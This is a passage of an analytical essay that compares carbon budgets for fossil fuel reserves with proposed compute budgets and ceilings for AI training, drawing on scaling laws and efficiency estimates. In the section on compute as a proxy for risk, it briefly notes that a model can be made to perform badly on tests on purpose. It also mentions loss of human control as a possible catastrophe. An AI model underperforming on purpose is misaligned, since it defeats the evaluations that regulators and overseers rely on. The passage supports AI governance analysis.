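The share of reserves that must stay in the ground in 2050 differs by no more than three percentage points between scenarios. Welsby et al. attribute this to the tight carbon budget, which leaves very little room for different choices. The scenarios differ more by 2100. With more biomass, 36 per cent of oil reserves stay in the ground instead of 42 per cent, because the extra carbon removal offsets the emissions from burning more oil.

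Under a fixed budget, cutting emissions in one place mainly allows more emissions elsewhere. In the case with lower demand, people in rich countries fly less, yet the same amount of oil stays in the ground. The cheapest plan still uses the whole budget, so the emissions saved on flights let road transport in developing countries take longer to give up oil.

The narrow range is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five cases use the same budget, inventory, model and aim of minimising cost. The case with slower carbon capture also came close to having no solution. The model could meet the budget only by using an imaginary "backstop" technology that removed 8.8 Gt in the 2090s. Welsby et al. didn't run a case without carbon capture, because it would have needed much more of this removal.

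*Global fossil fuel reduction pathways under different climate mitigation strategies and ambitions* compares many models and finds larger effects, particularly for gas. In scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, gas supply falls by an average of 42 per cent between 2020 and 2050. When the analysis limits carbon removal to what experts consider feasible, it falls by 84 per cent. With the same limit, the cut in oil rises from 62 to 70 per cent, and the cut in coal from 95 to 99 per cent. These are cuts in yearly supply, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of reserves, but they suggest that the gas figure depends most on carbon removal.

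### The earlier calculation for 2 °C

Welsby et al. took their method from McGlade and Ekins (2015), who asked the same question for a 2 °C limit in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*. McGlade and Ekins found that, with a budget of about 1,100 Gt for 2011 to 2050, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80 per cent of coal reserves should stay unused.

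| | McGlade and Ekins, 2 °C | Welsby and colleagues, 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Oil left in 2050 | 33% | 58% |
| Gas left in 2050 | 49% | 56% |
| Coal left in 2050 | 82% | 89% |
| Oil produced, 2018–2050 (billion barrels) | 1,129 | 748 |
| Gas produced, 2018–2050 (trillion cubic metres) | 136 | 100 |
| Coal produced, 2018–2050 (billion tonnes) | 113 | 105 |

The tighter limit mainly reduces the amount of oil that can be extracted. The amount of coal changes less because even the 2 °C plan leaves most of it in the ground. Welsby et al. also assumed lower costs for renewable energy and electric vehicles, which changed the results, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

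The figures in the gas row use different definitions of reserves. McGlade and Ekins counted *probable* as well as proved reserves, 192 trillion cubic metres in all, and found that 95 trillion must stay in the ground. Welsby et al. found that only 87 trillion must stay, but this was a larger share because their inventory was smaller.

### Why the cheapest plan, and is it fair?

The limit on total emissions is the physical part of the calculation, and the rest follows from the decision to minimise cost. Ignoring carbon removal and other sources of emissions, the world could also stay within 580 Gt by burning 31 per cent of its coal reserves and no oil or gas. This would have the same effect on the carbon budget, though it would be expensive and very bad for air quality.

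Pellegrini, Arsel and colleagues (2024), in *The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies*, instead choose which oil to leave in the ground by social and environmental criteria, such as whether a deposit lies under a biodiversity hotspot. McGlade himself told Pidcock (2015), in *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal*, that the cheapest plan was a starting point for talks about historical responsibility, equity and compensation, not a prescription.

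Many critics object that the least-cost rule is unfair. Rich countries have already grown richer from their oil, gas and coal, and the rule takes no account of that. It may require a poor country to leave its fuel in the ground simply because a richer one can extract more cheaply. In *An equitable redistribution of unburnable carbon*, Pye, Bradley and colleagues (2020) tested what would happen if poorer countries produced more of the remaining fuel. Welsby and his three co-authors all worked on that study, which used the same model as their 2021 paper.

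Welsby et al. added a carbon tax on fossil fuel production that varied with each region's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. The most developed regions paid the full rate, which started at $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reached $375 or $750 in 2050. A middle group, which included Russia and the Middle East, paid half. Africa, India and much of developing Asia paid nothing. The carbon budgets were 800 Gt for 1.75 °C and 1,170 Gt for 2 °C, compared with 580 Gt for 1.5 °C.

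Even these taxes shifted production to poorer countries slowly. Under the 1.75 °C budget, the poorest group produced about as much gas in 2040 as it would have without the tax. By 2060 it produced two to three times as much, but the world market had shrunk by then. Energy also cost more worldwide, because companies were extracting more expensive fuel and building new infrastructure for it. The added costs in richer regions far exceeded the savings in poorer ones, and poor countries that import fuel could end up worse off. Pye and colleagues conclude that the economic case for shifting production is weak, but that rich countries should still lead the phase-out and help poorer producers find other sources of income.

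Their result is an argument against moving production but not against compensation, which they didn't model. In the toy example, if a poor country owns the oil sands and gets all 140 tonnes of permitted emissions, it can extract 93 units, and the total cost of energy rises from $1,660 to about $2,213. The country earns at most $187, since nobody will pay more than the $10 price of clean energy. If the rest of the world paid it $300 to leave the oil sands alone, both sides would be better off. The cheapest plan can be fair to producers if they receive the payment, but the critics have good reason to doubt that they would. The least-cost rule determines only where extraction happens, so someone still has to negotiate who pays.

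Actual production doesn't follow the least-cost plan either. Pye and colleagues point out that production subsidies and other distortions often favour the more developed producers. A poor country asked to give up its oil for the sake of efficiency could reasonably ask rich countries to end those subsidies first.

### The smaller budget of 2026

When the study came out, Scientific American reported that the study's carbon budget was already out of date, because the IPCC had just published a much smaller one. Most of the difference came from the starting dates. The study's 580 Gt budget started in 2018, while the IPCC's 500 Gt budget started in 2020. The world emitted about 85 Gt in 2018 and 2019, so the study's budget had about 495 Gt left at the start of 2020, almost the same as the IPCC's.

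By the start of 2026, the world had emitted about 335 Gt of the 580 Gt budget that Welsby and his colleagues used, which would leave 245 Gt. The current estimate of the remaining budget is 130 Gt, and scientific revisions account for the difference of about 115 Gt.

A smaller budget raises the unextractable shares, and the size of the increase depends on which fuel is cut. If only coal were cut, the model's coal production to 2050 would have to fall by about 58 billion tonnes, and coal's unextractable share would rise from 89 to about 95 per cent. If only oil were cut, oil's unextractable share would rise from 58 to about 79 per cent, assuming each barrel emits roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The cheapest plan would probably spread the cut across all three fuels, but finding the new shares would take another model run.

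That run might have no solution. Price, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that 580 Gt was "essentially the very limit of what our model can solve for". In an earlier analysis, researchers using TIAM-UCL could not find a way to limit warming to 1.5 °C until they assumed that demand would grow more slowly and that forests and other natural systems would absorb more carbon dioxide.

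The world has also departed from the model, in which coal production had already peaked by 2021 and oil and gas production together fell by about 3 per cent a year. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels instead reached a record 38.1 Gt in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. A new calculation would have to start from that higher level and include steeper cuts, more carbon dioxide removal or a period above 1.5 °C.

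In *Challenges and opportunities of the full phase-out of fossil fuels*, Mori, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explore the first of these options with two other energy models. They find that ending fossil fuel use by 2050 would require much faster electrification, but may reduce the need for carbon removal. The unextractable share would then be whatever remained in the ground when extraction ended. If policymakers instead accept more carbon removal, producers can extract more of the same reserves.

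## Whether risk rises with total training compute as warming rises with total emissions

Welsby and his colleagues could start from a budget of 580 Gt because a single ratio, the TCRE, converts emissions into warming. One ratio is enough because carbon dioxide has four properties:

- A tonne has the same effect whoever emits it.
- The effects of separate sources add up.
- Warming is nearly proportional to the total.
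- It hardly matters when the emissions occur.

Training compute has none of these properties in full, though in some respects it comes closer than critics allow.

### What could stand in for temperature

A compute budget would limit the chance of a catastrophe, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers can't measure that chance directly, as they can measure the warming that a carbon budget limits, but they can measure what AI models are able to do. A counterpart to the TCRE would therefore need to link compute to capability, and then capability to risk.

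Some scales now measure AI capability across many kinds of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, so models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

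Another measure is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line fit between their index and the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85 per cent of the variation between models, so the two measures agree fairly well.

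Linking capability to risk is much harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial to find out whether non-experts could build one with a model's help. Plotting risk against capability would take many such trials, with models of different sizes and for different kinds of harm.

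### Gains from more compute in one run

During training, a language model's *loss* is the size of its error in predicting text. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and the formula that describes the fall is called a *scaling law*. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a common form, which can be written as

loss ≈ b × C^(−a),

where C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller runs. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data.

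Suppose the exponent a is 0.05 and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.00. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then reach 1.78, and one of 10²⁶ would reach 1.59. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent. But going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ takes 9 × 10²⁴ extra FLOP, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes ten times as many for a slightly smaller drop in loss.

Test scores follow a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would get 69 per cent right with ten times the compute and 83 per cent with a hundred times.

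On the index from Ho and colleagues, the relation is

capability = k × ln(C) + constant,

with an average k of 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It adds the same amount whether the increase is from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so no fixed amount of capability belongs to each FLOP.

A logarithmic relationship between compute and capability doesn't by itself rule out a budget. Carbon dioxide's heating effect is also logarithmic, but the ocean's weakening uptake cancels this out. Risk could offset the logarithm for compute if it rose steeply enough with capability. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 4.2. Risk would therefore be proportional to compute if a model that could do tasks 4.2 times as long were ten times as dangerous. That is possible,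 but no one has measured it, and no known mechanism would keep the two effects in balance as the ocean does.

Risk might also rise in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right 59 per cent of the time, so steady progress looks like a jump. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are still often the ones that matter. This seems right for weapons, since a nearly correct recipe may not work at all. If so, risk could stay close to zero over a long stretch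 of compute and then rise quickly, and an average ratio of risk to compute would be misleading on both sides of the jump.

### Ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are not one run of 10²⁶

Ten power stations that each emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide cause the same warming as one that emits ten million. If ten companies each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the result is ten models of roughly similar ability that have learned much of the same material. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP with equally good methods would produce a model that scores about 0.39 higher on the index than any of them.

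In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider almost exactly this case, in which a developer joins ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one larger model. They recommend that the law count only the largest of the ten, rather than the combined 10²⁶ FLOP, because joining models mostly draws on abilities that the parts already have. They take a similar view of systems that send each question to whichever of several models is likely to answer it best. They concede that a developer could exploit the rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

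Separate training runs can be combined into a more accurate model when they start from the same one. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes training several branches from one partly trained model and then merging their parameters. At 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP of this additional training, the fitted accuracy was 68.4 per cent with merging and 66.5 per cent with one continuous run. Four merged branches with 24 times as much compute reached 69.0 per cent. The gain from merging is small, and companies that keep their models secret from one another can't obtain it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute of a shared starting model once and add the compute of each branch.

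### How much models differ at the same compute

In Mertens and colleagues' data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, differences in training compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. On the MMLU-Pro test, that is the difference between 50 and 78 per cent correct with the same compute. For hard mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

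The evidence better supports a budget for frontier training, which covers exactly the models for which Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. But they got that figure by breaking down the scores of the top models at the beginning and end of their data, between which training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Over so wide a range, compute would outweigh almost any other factor. The figure is weaker evidence about two frontier models from the same year, one of which uses twice as much compute as the other.

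In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that only the top 2 per cent exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 54 per cent on hard mathematics and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On four of six tests, a curve for one period predicted the next period's top scores well. On mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. Most of the periods were only three months long, so even the four stable curves may not hold for the decade or more that a budget would have to last.

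These top scores rose consistently with compute, whereas models without fine-tuning sometimes scored lower than models trained with less compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to the best result a developer could get than to the result of a particular training run. The best possible result may be more useful for assessing safety, because one unusually capable model can be enough to cause harm.

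Time horizons also track compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Over about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after correcting for how far each model was from the most efficient balance of size and training data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some sign that gains shrink at larger scales.

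### Reinforcement learning

Most of these results concern pre-training. Developers now also spend heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in its o3 model as in o1. They fitted the following curve to experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time:

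R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C½ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 0.31, A is 0.61 and B is 1. The model solves 46 per cent of problems at C½, 58 per cent with ten times as much compute and 61 per cent with a hundred times as much. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the method. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model.

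The ceiling may matter less in practice than it appears to on the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs stop long before they reach it, and that a simple logarithmic formula fits them about as well as the curve with a ceiling. Both formulas gave reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. A budget meant to last for years would need predictions for tens or thousands of times more compute.

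Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell from inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10¹¹ to learn from the move. A count that left out the practice games would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

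### Inference as a way around a training limit

A trained model can often do better if it reasons for longer before it answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude. Ord warns that such gains could undermine rules based on training compute, since developers could reach the capabilities those rules were meant to catch without needing a larger training run.

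*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked this against newer data. Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, while models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2. The difference in inference FLOP may be smaller still, since smaller models usually need fewer operations per token.

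He is still right that inference doesn't make training compute irrelevant. In every period he studied, gains levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token, though on a few easier tests the smaller one gained as much or more. On most tests, the number of tokens that models can use productively has also grown over time, so the capability that inference can add under a training limit is probably growing too.

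How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A company that uses 100 times as much inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips, which limits any danger from millions of AI workers. This limit gives little protection against someone who needs answers to a few questions about a biological weapon and can pay for a long chain of reasoning. As Ord notes, the extra inference would make more models good enough for that person's purpose.

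### Why timing matters

For carbon dioxide, two delayed effects nearly cancel, so a tonne emitted in 2026 and one emitted in 2036 cause about the same peak warming. Delaying compute also has two opposing effects. Later FLOP can do more because methods improve, but people may also be better prepared for later models. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability can become less dangerous once people have built defences against it, including defences that use AI. If software companies had five years to fix weaknesses before anyone trained a model that could exploit them, the same FLOP would do less damage.

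There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel, and no estimate of their size. If preparation is effective, a slow path to a given total of training compute is safer than a fast one. A cumulative budget allows either path to that total, while a limit on yearly growth can prevent the fast one.

### The best case for counting the total

The strongest reason to add up compute across runs is that developers use the results of one run in others. They use small experiments to decide how to train large models, train one model on another's output, and fine-tune the same base model repeatedly. When counting a model's compute, Erben and colleagues leave out abandoned experiments because these advance the field in general, and reusable synthetic data because other models can learn from it. Both reasons justify the exclusions for a single model, but they equally support counting this compute in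 a global total.

Whitfill and colleagues' theory of progress contains a running total of this kind. They assume that methods improve according to

rate of improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is how far methods multiply the effect of training compute, E is the compute used for experiments at a given time, and β and λ are positive constants. If λ is 1, it follows that A^β rises in proportion to all the experimental compute used so far. A model's time horizon then depends on A multiplied by the compute of its own training run. In such a world, the total and the largest run both matter, and a sensible agreement would limit both.

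The theory also implies that halving the growth in research compute would halve the growth in time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI will reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. But they assume that experiments are limited by chips and not by researchers, partly to keep the mathematics simple. If AI systems that do research can find better methods without more compute, the link between progress and the running total of compute breaks. Secrecy also weakens that link, since other companies may learn nothing from an experiment at one company.

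A separate argument is that more models mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each model's risk is small and independent of the others, so the risks can be added, and let the risk from one model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP equal 1.

| A model's risk is proportional to | Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP | One model of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of its compute | 10 | 3.2 |
| its compute | 10 | 10 |
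| the square of its compute | 10 | 100 |

The middle row is the only one in which a cumulative budget limits risk as a carbon budget limits warming. The budget is too lenient towards small runs in the top row and far too lenient towards large ones in the bottom row. People who worry most about a sudden loss of control tend to expect something like the bottom row, in which nearly all the danger comes from the most capable model. Risk from careless or malicious users could be closer to the top row, because every additional model gives them another chance. Adding up the risks from separate models is also doubtful, because companies use similar data and methods, so a flaw in one model is likely to appear in the others.

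### Compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators use compute despite these problems because they can measure little else before training. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance, and outsiders can check the estimate from the hardware without seeing the model's design. Large runs are also so expensive that a compute rule does not affect most universities and small companies. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but only once the model exists, and a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of training data.

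The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, and that a count of FLOP does not account for data quality or better training techniques. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They report, for example, that a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. They reply that European regulators can also designate a model as dangerous for its capabilities, whatever its compute, and can revise the threshold. They recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study.

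This is a good defence of compute as a filter, but it doesn't apply to a budget. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, and if it misses a dangerous one, regulators have a second way to catch it. A budget includes no later evaluation of the model. If a harmless weather model and a dangerous general one both counted as frontier training, they would use the same amount of the budget per FLOP.

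Scholefield and colleagues also report the objection that scaling laws are only observed regularities, not laws of nature. The TCRE is also a regularity, but physicists understand the separate effects behind it and can say when it would fail. Nobody has a comparable account of why a given number of FLOP should produce a given ability, let alone a given risk.

### Whether there is a counterpart to the TCRE

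In the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used, ten times the compute adds between 0.28 and 0.46 to their index, which gives a rough coefficient for capability. The highest value is 1.7 times the lowest, while the top of the likely range for the TCRE is 2.3 times the bottom. The capability figure looks more certain only because it comes from 12 models by one company. It is the spread of three estimates, not a range that scientists think probably contains the true value. Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold difference in efficiency better shows how far an individual model can be from the average.

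More importantly, this coefficient applies to the logarithm of the compute in one run, whereas a cumulative budget needs a coefficient for the sum over all runs. There is also no estimate of how much risk rises with capability. A compute version of the budget formula would divide an acceptable risk by the risk per FLOP, but nobody knows the risk per FLOP even to within a factor of a thousand. On present evidence, the size of the largest run is a better guide to danger than the world's total training compute, which supports a per-run ceiling more than a cumulative budget.

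## How better algorithms and copied models change what a budget buys

A ceiling on training compute limits capability only as long as a given number of FLOP produces about the same capability. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whenever people emit it, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. They call this *algorithmic progress*, although some of it comes from better training data.

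### Effective compute

Suppose developers in 2030 can reach any given capability with a tenth of the compute they needed in 2027. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 then gives the same result as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027. *Effective compute* puts both runs on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year.

With 2027 as the reference year, both runs have an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP.

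A limit in FLOP restricts only training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative figure of tenfold. If an agreement froze the size of the largest run and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow two- to sixfold a year.

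### How fast efficiency is improving

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023, and this was the standard estimate for some time. Newer estimates of the yearly factor range from 1.6 to 60, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates come from small, controlled experiments. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the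 two gains. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the records of a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. He found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, and about 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data.

Estimates from the records of real models are higher. Ho and colleagues used their capability index to work out how much scores rise with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to efficiency. At constant compute, capability rose by 0.297 a year. Since the index rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, the yearly gain is

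e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on the second number. Estimating that number from the Llama 2 models alone gives fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest estimates. For each level of capability, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was 60-fold. This method often relies on very few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

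Scher's estimate also covers *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute developers need to match what someone else has already done. Developers can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's output, and Ho and colleagues left out models trained this way. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, efficiency gains shared by all developers came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But the least compute with which any major developer reached a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Catch-up progress determines how many developers can soon match the best model possible under a compute ceiling, while that model's capability depends on progress at the frontier.

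In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for training as a whole, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, though he focuses mainly on the compute needed to run models. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable figure for an example, but the estimates vary too widely to write it into a treaty.

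### A ceiling that has to fall

Suppose an agreement sets a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP per run and efficiency triples every year. After three years, methods are 3³ = 27 times as efficient, so a permitted run can produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the agreement began. To keep the capability of the best permitted model constant, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to

10²⁷ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

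The table shows how far the ceiling would have to fall at other rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Ceiling at the start | Ceiling after 3 years | Ceiling after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, eight H100s at 35 per cent of full speed could reach the ten-year ceiling in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later.

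A cumulative budget has a further problem, because developers get more from it by waiting. If the world uses a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP in the first year, the effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP. If it uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year for ten years while efficiency triples annually, the effective compute is

10²⁷ × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹) ≈ 3 × 10³¹ FLOP,

about 3,000 times as much. Two-thirds of it comes from the last year. A carbon budget has no such loophole.

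Regulators could instead set the budget in effective compute and weight each FLOP by the algorithmic efficiency of the time. If efficiency tripled every year, a FLOP would count once in the first year, three times in the second and nine times in the third. At 10²⁷ FLOP a year, a budget that would otherwise last ten years would run out before the end of the third. But whoever set the weight would need to know how fast efficiency was improving. After three years, the weight would be about 4 if efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year and 1,000 if it improved tenfold. That uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty in the TCRE, the warming per tonne of CO₂ emitted.

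A schedule fixed in advance could also go wrong if progress speeds up. Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems take over more of AI research while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay constant. In 49 per cent of his simulations, progress kept accelerating. He warns against reading this as a probability, and his model doesn't account for researchers running short of compute for experiments.

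### Whether a limit would slow the search for better methods

A compute limit might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, if better methods depend on large experiments. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pre-training techniques used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the published details allowed, he estimated the total FLOP used in the experiments that introduced each technique and the speed of the hardware.

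Many of the techniques took little compute to develop. The experiments for the *transformer*, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 techniques took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training whole models.

Barnett then asked which techniques researchers could still have developed under a cap. He considered one cap on total compute, set at the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and another on hardware speed, set at that of eight H100s. Each would have allowed about half of the techniques, and he concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two caps would have blocked different work. For example, only the speed cap would have blocked ZeRO, a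 way of spreading a large model over many chips, because its development took hardly any FLOP but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and everything that companies kept secret, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute. Among techniques that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress.

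Half of the techniques may also account for much more or less than half of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without important techniques to measure what each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. The researchers then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

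Both changes are in Barnett's catalogue. The transformer would have fit easily under either cap, while the Chinchilla experiments took 10²³ FLOP, some 50 times the GPT-2 cap. So a cap would not have prevented the invention of the transformer, but it would have blocked much of the benefit, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer reduced the compute needed, relative to the LSTM, by about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. They estimate that someone limited to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only a 20-fold improvement in efficiency from all the algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023.

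If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress comes from larger runs and would stop under a fixed ceiling. Lowering the ceiling would also undo some of the gains developers already have. The table above would then overstate how quickly a ceiling has to fall. But the evidence is thin at the scale that matters. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

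Researchers may also need large runs to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small models and fail in large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models of AI research. Additional research effort can easily replace compute in one, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for experiments that must grow along with frontier models. The data are too limited to show which is more accurate.

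All of this evidence comes from years when compute was growing fast, so researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit could lead researchers to methods that make ever better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Better data may also help. It mattered more than better model design in Patel and Han's small runs, though they note that researchers can filter the same web text only so many times.

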